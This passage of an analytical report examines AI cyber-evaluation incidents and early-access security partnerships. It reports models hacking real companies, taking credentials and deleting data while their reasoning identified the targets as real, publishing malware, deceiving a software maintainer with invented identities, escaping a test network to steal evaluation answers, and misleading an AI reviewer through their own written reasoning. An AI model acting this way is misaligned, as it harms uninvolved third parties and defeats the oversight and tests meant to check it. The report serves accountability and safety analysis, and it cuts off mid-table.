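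Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The company came across them in August while assembling material for an outside review, and found a fourth incident, from January. The table combines Anthropic's July report with its longer assessment from September.

| Model | What it did | How the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has examined this case in less depth, but does not consider it more severe than the others |
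| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Its written reasoning identified the company as real, and it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code registry; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The registry's automated defences removed the software after about an hour |
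| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

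That is fairly reassuring, but when Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the incidents, Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and the harm therefore unreal. The large search did catch the Mythos 5 case, so it may not share this weakness, but a model's account of its own actions can evidently mislead an AI reviewer.

Irregular's other customers had been affected too. On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed a case of its own in early August (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said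 that all four developers' cases were part of one issue, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

Constantin sensibly treats the failures as a problem of managing a supplier, because they came from one badly configured environment. If four laboratories had separately lost control of four models, the lesson would have been about what models can do. The bad configuration explains how the models got onto the internet, which took no skill, but not why they attacked what they found there.

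In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped by itself. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

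Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck. Anthropic now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards finishing the task, and their behaviour as reckless.

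In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates carry over to real systems, but the rates are high enough that a tester shouldn't count on the model's judgement to make up for an open network.

### Who noticed, and which checks were missing

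Neither company noticed the January incident for about six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected the activity either. Anthropic started looking on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By July 24 it had identified the first three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

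Several ordinary precautions could have prevented the break-ins or shortened them. Neither company had properly checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Neither monitored the runs closely enough to intervene, although each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and neither reviewed the transcripts or network logs thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

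Anthropic also told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, which was false, and didn't tell them which systems were off limits.

Irregular was responsible for the fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain. In its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm said it normally runs a background check on such names and had missed this one because the domain was not widely known. It also argued that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design.

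This is a fair description of how hard it is to pick out one forbidden attack among thousands of permitted ones. But someone can find out whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet by testing the connection before the run starts, without reading any attack logs.

Time pressure may have contributed. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves at least thousands of simulations. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers were complaining of getting far less time with models before release. Irregular does not blame the deadlines for the open connection, but they can't have left much time to check the set-up.

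### Irregular's post-mortem and METR's review

In its post-mortem, published in August, Irregular said that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", that it had fixed the problem before the first public disclosure, and that the affected parties had been notified. It had disabled the evaluation and was planning more manual review of what models do, better monitoring, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

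The claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Irregular mainly discussed the one involving the company name. The incidents could still have a common cause, such as the same missing network control, but Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular did not say how many incidents there were or when they happened. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not check anything in the post. He also thought Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of breaches at its customers could mislead readers, since the victims were third parties.

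Some of the criticism went too far. The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular had said whether they were. Irregular's account of its timing, however, was worse than its critics could have known. The firm said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until September.

Irregular and Anthropic also described the cause differently. Anthropic attributed the failure to a misunderstanding, which suggests that one company expected a closed network and the other supplied an open one. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Both accounts may be true,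 but a future customer would want to know which problem mattered more, because clearer paperwork would prevent a misunderstanding, while a forgotten setting calls for a technical check.

Anthropic engaged METR, a research organisation, to investigate all four Claude incidents independently. Under the agreement Anthropic described in September, METR gets broad access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic disclosed more of the terms than OpenAI or Irregular did for the Astra tests. But the access it described is to its own records and staff, so METR may learn more about the models' behaviour than about how Irregular ran its network.

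### AISI's incident and the Hugging Face breach

AISI had its own incident the same month, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

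OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face after breaking out of a test network that was supposed to be closed. ComplexDiscovery reported that the models exploited a zero-day in software that supplied the test environment with code packages, moved to a machine with internet access and then entered Hugging Face's systems. They took the answers to the evaluation from Hugging Face's production database.

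| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test | OpenAI's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake, while the prompt said there was none | Granted deliberately, without instructions on how to use it | Blocked, until the models exploited an unknown flaw |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts about six months after the earliest known incident | AISI's security team, within about three days of the first unsanctioned action | Hugging Face's security team, independently of OpenAI's disclosure |
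| Result | Break-ins at several organisations | Attempted attacks and deception, with no resulting harm found | A break-in at Hugging Face and stolen test answers |

AISI reacted much faster than Irregular or Anthropic. Its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28, and within about an hour AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The team caught the problem through general network monitoring, as AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI did not tell OpenAI until August 3 that one of OpenAI's models was involved.

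Anthropic's and AISI's rates of bad runs cannot be meaningfully compared, mainly because AISI deliberately gave every run internet access, so every run was an opportunity to misuse it. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI had 10 in 122, or about one in 12, a rate roughly 1,900 times as high.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access, but it is unclear how many actually had it. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times the headline figure. The prompts also differed. Claude had been told it had no internet access, whereas AISI's agents had access so that they could download tools.

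Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope, including failed attempts. AISI's total might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

AISI's runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely. The result depended heavily on the model. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, as did one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, while the other five models had no such case in 44 runs.

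### Realism against isolation

The incidents started a debate about whether testers should ever connect a model to the internet. By late August, Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI laboratories and security firms were rethinking their methods.

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is, and a developer could release it with safeguards that are too weak. AISI had connected its agents to the internet for the same reason. It admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

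The argument for isolating a test is that a mistake harms other people who never agreed to take part. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing access to the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

Irregular's argument is reasonable in general but doesn't excuse its own failure, since its tests were supposed to be closed. The argument applies better to AISI, though even AISI's tests had more access than they needed. A tester can supply hacking tools locally, but a closed network can't easily reproduce the large amount of public information about real companies and their staff. Isolation therefore probably reduces realism most in tests of reconnaissance and deception, and least in tests of finding flaws in software that the tester can install locally.

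In practice, isolation has mostly won. Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new containment process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Anthropic paused outside testing of its unreleased models, then resumed it after asking every organisation that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

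- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic considers exceptions case by case.
- Have the model try to escape the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each challenge can be solved, because a model stuck on an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- State what is in and out of scope, and word limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works if the connection turns out to be open.
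- Monitor the model live, and end any run that leaves its scope.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, with live monitoring, redesigned evaluations and tighter controls on internet access. Staff now have to justify this access, which used to be the default. In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

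A closed network may soon not be enough to contain a test. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline set-up for training and testing. When the company had its strongest models attack it, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. AISI had reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A firm bidding to test the next model will therefore need stronger containment than the ordinary closed network that would have been enough in Irregular's case.

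### What the failures mean for the scores

A model could not have raised its score by breaking into an uninvolved company's systems, because the flag was inside Irregular's simulated network. Seven bad runs among so many would also hardly change the average score.

The open connection could have affected other runs less visibly. Anthropic searched for attacks on real systems, so it could have missed runs in which a model looked up a technique or downloaded a tool and then solved the challenge as intended. The answers to Irregular's private challenges were probably not online, but general help was. A score achieved with that help might be a good estimate of what an attacker with internet access could do, but it would be wrong to report it as a score from an isolated test or compare it with one. Irregular's post-mortem doesn't mention recalculating any results.

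Faulty tasks, by contrast, could have lowered scores. In at least two of the first three incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching its simulated target, according to Anthropic. If the target was unreachable, a failed run shows only that the test was broken. Some of AISI's prompts caused a similar problem by wrongly leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope.

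Scores from Irregular's long, multi-stage scenarios before late July 2026 are the most open to doubt. Irregular said the problem was in an advanced evaluation set, which it didn't name but whose description resembles CyScenarioBench. The September tests of Astra came after the fix and, according to Irregular, ran offline.

The Hugging Face breach undermines a test score more directly, because the models stole the answers. Anyone who only counted correct answers would have credited the models with solving problems they hadn't solved, and missed the much more alarming ability they used to cheat. Less dramatic cheating is common too. On the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its own cyber capability tests. A score is therefore more credible if someone has read the transcripts behind it.

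The break-ins in Irregular's tests are weak evidence of hacking skill, because the models used basic techniques against poorly protected targets, and Irregular says most frontier models could have done the same. The break-ins are better evidence of how far a model will go to finish a task, which a count of captured flags doesn't measure. Anthropic's separate pre-release checks of model behaviour had not revealed the problem either.

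## What early-access partners can and cannot vouch for

An access partner can test a model on its own software, so it doesn't need a simulated company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release generally. Several then described the model publicly. Some listed flaws they had found and repaired, while others offered little more than advertising.

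### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists three major sellers of security products among the launch partners: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. The others were Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so they could search their own code and open-source code for flaws.

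Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. Split evenly among 50 participants, the credits would come to at most $2 million each. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

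In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that by late August Anthropic was offering the hacking skills of a newer model, Mythos 5, through security partners' products.

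On October 6, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and each can have up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access, the tier for existing Glasswing members, allows authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It is limited to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic and the US government review applicants jointly.

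### What the partners reported

*Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) reproduces the launch statements of six partners. The table sorts these statements by what supports them, along with later results from Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

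| Company | What it reported | Support |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, April | AI has cut the time from discovering a flaw to exploiting it from months to minutes | Impression |
| Cisco, April | It can find and fix flaws at a pace and scale that used to be impossible | Impression |
| AWS, April | The model is already helping to strengthen its code | Impression |
| Linux Foundation, April | The programme could give open-source maintainers the security help they lack | Hope for the future |
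| Palo Alto Networks, April | The model found complex flaws that earlier models missed entirely | Comparison with other models, without figures |
| Microsoft, April | The model did substantially better than earlier ones on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's own public benchmark | Comparison with other models, without figures |
| Cloudflare, May | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Count, relayed by Anthropic |
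| Palo Alto Networks, May | 75 flaws across more than 130 products | Confirmed and patched, but found with several models |
| Mozilla, April | 271 flaws in one version of Firefox | Confirmed and patched |

Besides a short launch statement, CrowdStrike published what it called an assessment, *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It concluded that frontier AI capabilities "compound" when combined with threat intelligence, visibility across a company's machines and fast enforcement, all of which CrowdStrike sells. It gave no test results for the model and no examples of flaws the model had found. CrowdStrike also wrote that "Model safety is the builder's responsibility", so citing the company as having vouched for the model's safety credits it with a judgement it declined to make.

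Palo Alto Networks was much more specific in May than in April. Its product chief, Lee Klarich, told Axios that about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, that the work needed a lot of human expertise, and that the company had spent a "tremendous amount of time" building the harness. In internal testing, the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time. These figures are useful, partly because some are unflattering. But as Cybersecurity Dive reported, the company was testing Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Mythos Preview, so nobody can tell from the combined figures how much Mythos contributed.

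The size of the increase also depends on what is counted. Axios compared the 75 flaws with the five to ten that Palo Alto Networks usually finds in a month. The company published the 75 flaws as 26 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), compared with its usual five or so. One CVE can cover several flaws, so the fivefold rise in CVEs is probably the safer comparison.

The security blog flyingpenguin checked the 26 against the company's own advisory feed and found 23, plus a bulletin about browser updates. The company had rated three entries high and none critical. flyingpenguin pointed out that attackers had been exploiting a critical flaw in the company's firewalls since April, and that the company did not credit AI with finding it. A count of discoveries doesn't show what the search missed, though this flaw may not be an example, since it isn't clear whether the company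 had scanned that component before the attacks began.

flyingpenguin's broader argument, that ordinary code analysers have found these kinds of bug for 20 years, is weaker. A security company presumably runs such tools already, and they hadn't found these particular bugs.

The partners' combined total is harder to assess. In the May report, Anthropic wrote that they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, but did not say who had rated them or how many the partners had fixed. The model's own ratings can be too high. In a separate scan of open-source software, outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

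### Firefox and other evidence that outsiders can check

Mozilla was not a named launch partner but got early access to Mythos Preview through an existing collaboration with Anthropic. In April, it announced that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

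Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported that Mozilla had rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla also made 12 of the bug reports public, though it normally keeps such reports private for several months after a fix. One described a 15-year-old bug in the code for a common page element, and another described a 20-year-old bug in a component that transforms documents.

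Mozilla also explained why its public advisories didn't match its announcement. Three grouped entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, including some that Mozilla had found by other methods. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

An outside researcher can read one of the open reports, find the fix in Firefox's public source code, and try to reproduce the fault in an older version. If that succeeds, it shows that the flaw was real and that Mozilla fixed it. The 12 open reports are about 4% of the total, and Mozilla picked them to cover a range of components, so they may not be typical of the rest.

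It is harder to check how much the model contributed. An earlier scan of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, and the scan with Mythos Preview led to twelve times as many. Between the two scans, however, Mozilla built its own harness, which runs test cases to filter out false reports. Mozilla says the better harness was one of the two main reasons for the improvement. The earlier fixes also left fewer flaws for Mythos Preview to find. A clean comparison would run both models on the same code with the same harness and budget.

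Mozilla was also careful about severity. Its count of 180 high-severity flaws doesn't measure how many ways an attacker could take over a computer. Mozilla rates a bug high when it sees symptoms such as memory corruption, usually without building an exploit to find out whether an attacker could use the bug. Firefox also confines each website to its own sandbox, so an attacker would generally need to combine several flaws to take over a machine. Several of the open reports assume that the attacker already controls a sandboxed process.

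Few of the other results come with this much detail. In June, Schneier (2026) was far less impressed than he had been by the Firefox number, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. (He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.) Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this means outsiders can't check the claim for months.

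Anthropic (2026) offers a partial remedy for its open-source findings by publishing a hash of each one on its disclosure dashboard. A hash is a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. Anthropic also leaves withdrawn entries on the list, so it can't remove embarrassing ones unnoticed. The hash doesn't show that a flaw is real or serious, and readers still need the details or the maintainer's response to judge that.

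### Why a pile of flaws does not show that release is safe

Suppose a company uses a model to find 400 serious flaws in its own products. This shows that the model can find serious flaws, so an attacker with the same model might find them too. Unless the company can fix the flaws and get the fixes installed before attackers have the model, the result is a warning about release rather than good news.

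Mozilla could fix its flaws quickly because more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The figures for open-source software, which are separate from the partners' ten thousand, show how far repairs have fallen behind. The May numbers come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November numbers come from Anthropic's dashboard.

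| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. The backlog is somewhat overstated because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the backlog. A patch also protects only those who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation.

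Partners' experience is even less informative about safeguards. They were trusted users doing work that a public version of the model would have to restrict, so they had no particular reason to test whether a criminal could get past the restrictions. None of the six launch statements claimed the model would be safe in general use. Palo Alto Networks wanted "defenders everywhere" to have the model before attackers did. CrowdStrike said the danger was "not a reason to slow down", a policy opinion that doesn't follow from anything it reported about the model.

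Anthropic did not treat its partners' success as grounds for release either. In the same May report, it wrote that it had not yet released such a model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

### Selection, confidentiality and continued access

Anthropic chose which partners would use Mythos Preview and which of their statements to print on its launch page, so a company that had tried the model for a few weeks and found nothing new was unlikely to be quoted. The first partners were also unusual. Large software companies have staff who can build a harness, tell real flaws from false ones and write fixes, so their results probably overstate what an average company would achieve with the same model.

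Confidentiality terms may have affected what partners could publish. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote in a letter released in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) that Anthropic had made participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from warning other organisations about critical flaws. But Anthropic told Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that partners themselves had asked for the confidentiality protections in their contracts because they feared becoming targets (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

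The two accounts disagree mainly about who wanted the restrictions. In May, Anthropic told partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, the media or the public, if they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Partners had made their launch statements under the earlier terms. The permission Babu describes is broad, but it concerns flaws and methods for finding them, so it is less clear whether a partner could also publish an unfavourable review of the model.

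Partners can also lose their access. Under the October rules, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security company needs separate approval for each service or product in which it uses the model for customers, and can lose access if it goes ahead without it. These are sensible rules for a dangerous tool, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has used them against a critic.

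But a company can be cautious without anyone threatening it. By August, Palo Alto Networks (2026) was promoting Frontier AI Defense, a consulting service in which its staff use Mythos 5 to look for ways into a customer's systems. If it lost access to the model, it would have to rebuild the service around another one. flyingpenguin goes further, describing Glasswing as a marketing partnership in which members vouch for the model's ability, which justifies limiting access to those members, and then sell the resulting products.

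The incentives flyingpenguin describes are real, but they don't make the evidence false. Mozilla's fixes are in the Firefox code whatever its relationship with Anthropic, and Palo Alto Networks volunteered its false-alarm rate. Incentives should make a reader more doubtful of statements that outsiders can't check, such as CrowdStrike's and Cisco's. Those incentives matter much less for a flaw with a public report and a patch.

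### OpenAI's programmes and the August letter

OpenAI opened its access more widely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added tiers that offered more powerful capabilities to users who completed more verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the successor.

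In June, OpenAI brought these efforts together under the name Daybreak. Daybreak included Patch the Planet, an effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects find and repair flaws. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, had agreed to take part. Given the backlog of unpatched flaws, repairs may help these projects more than another list of bugs.

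OpenAI expanded Daybreak again in August. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes placing the company's models directly in security partners' products and services. Some members also got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse high-risk tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that users must verify their identity, accept continuous monitoring and sign binding agreements.

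CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks take part in both developers' programmes, so they can compare the models. Klarich told Axios that the models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaw. His comparison is more informative than the praise on OpenAI's page for prospective partners, where the internet company Akamai is "encouraged by the early capabilities" of GPT-5.5. A firm with two suppliers depends less on either one, but it may still want to stay on good terms with both.

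On August 27, many of the same companies signed a joint appeal, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Check Point. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They asked AI companies to provide "responsible model access" and governments to expand trusted access programmes faster. These measures would give vetted defenders capable models earlier than other users, or with fewer restrictions.

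The signatories gave no measurements and didn't assess any particular model. Many of them had used restricted models, so their alarm deserves some weight, but a reader can't tell which of them relied on their own tests. They also proposed that hospitals, water utilities and local governments get help "through trusted security providers and partners", a description that fits several signatories.

They suggested that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. This would improve the evidence, because partners have so far mostly reported how many flaws they found, which is easier to count but further from what the public needs to know.

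### The case for partnership

The main argument for early access is that it gives defenders time. Mozilla's engineers think attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expensive human effort looking for it. If a model can find every flaw that a skilled person could, and the software's maker runs it first, that search is no longer worthwhile. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that people can, and that it had found no flaw an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla concluded that the flaws are finite and that defenders "finally have a chance to win".

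This depends on makers fixing flaws faster than they create new ones. Mozilla itself warned that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case the supply of bugs might keep growing. It also depends on how long the head start lasts, which nobody knows. In May, Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to gain broad access to such capabilities in three to five months. A month earlier, according to flyingpenguin, the company had said six to 18 months, and it didn't explain the change. Anthropic estimated in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

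Partners also learn things that a contracted tester would struggle to find out. When Mozilla read the logs from its harness, it saw the model repeatedly try a method of escaping the sandbox that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing each bug separately. Mozilla could not have learned from a cyber range score that this defence was worth the effort. Palo Alto Networks' false-alarm rate and the average of two weeks it takes to patch a serious open-source flaw are similarly practical facts that bear directly on how much defenders would gain from a release.

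The head start isn't equally useful to everyone. Gottheimer objected that the first group left out many organisations of all sizes, and Anthropic's June expansion only partly addressed this objection. A Firefox user benefits from Mozilla's access by installing an update. A small water utility with old control software benefits only if its supplier also has access and writes a fix, and the utility can install it without interrupting the water supply.

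## Checking who pays and who profits

A security firm can profit from an alarming verdict on a model, a reassuring one, or both at once. To correct for the firm's financial interest, a reader has to work out which verdict would earn the firm money and whether that verdict concerns the model's capability, its safeguards or its release.

### Which verdict pays

Cybersecurity firms sell more when customers think attackers have become more dangerous. On April 23, 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition with companies such as Accenture and EY to fix the flaws that frontier models were finding in business software. The offer included a "Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service", according to Softprom's *CrowdStrike Launches Project QuiltWorks, Uniting the Cybersecurity Industry* (2026). A company selling such a service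 would gain little by announcing that the latest model was less dangerous than people feared.

QuiltWorks also runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI is a member of the coalition. CrowdStrike therefore has a reason to want access to those models. It is less clear that such a firm gains from general release, because while a model is restricted, a firm with privileged access can offer its customers something that most rivals can't.

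A contracted tester wants the developer to hire it again. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reported "millions in annual revenue" and described work with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government. Few companies build frontier models, so losing one as a customer would hurt a tester's business. A tester can please the developer by playing down the danger, but a high capability score can also be good publicity, especially if the safeguards did well too. Developers would probably most welcome a finding that their model is both very capable and well protected.

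Irregular had also raised $80 million, in a round led by the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and it both builds defences and runs tests. Its investors gain if developers and governments think AI is dangerous enough to need a lot of testing and protection. Its fees give it a reason not to upset any particular developer. An investor in the developer would usually gain from a release. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells access to its models and competes with it, so Amazon's overall interest is harder to determine.

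Competition can also bias a firm's verdict in either direction. Anthropic now offers its own security tools, and a firm that fears losing customers to them could understate the model's abilities or exaggerate its danger in the hope that someone restricts it.

| The firm's interest | What it would be tempted to say |
|---|---|
| Selling defences | Attackers with this model are a severe threat |
| Building products on the model | The developer should release it, or at least keep giving partners access |
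| Winning repeat testing contracts | Whatever the developer hopes to hear, often that the model is strong and its safeguards work |
| Raising money for a testing business | AI needs much more testing |
| Holding a stake in the developer | The model is valuable and safe to release |
| Competing with the developer | The model is overrated, or too dangerous for general use |

CrowdStrike fits at least three of these rows. In April, it warned about what attackers would do with models like Mythos Preview and said the danger was no reason to slow down. Its interests in alarm and in release concern different questions, so they don't cancel out. Fear of the model's capability sells protection, and the model's continued availability supports the products built on it. A firm with both interests does best if the threat is severe and the release goes ahead anyway.

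CrowdStrike may sincerely believe both things, and both may be true. On capability alone, its interests conflict. Selling defences gives it a reason to overstate what the model can do, while competing with AI developers can give it a reason to understate it. We therefore can't tell from CrowdStrike's interests whether it overstates the model's capability, understates it or gets it about right.

### What the share prices show

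Investors changed their minds about which of these interests mattered most. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% after Fortune revealed in March 2026 that Anthropic was testing Mythos. Investors worried that such models would reduce demand for traditional security products. They had the same worry in February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security.

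The table covers the two security companies that became the best-known Glasswing partners. The figures for March and the partner announcement come from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, those for April 9 from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, and those for May from Bloomberg Law's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026).

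| Period in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March, one day | Fortune reveals Mythos | −7% | −6% |
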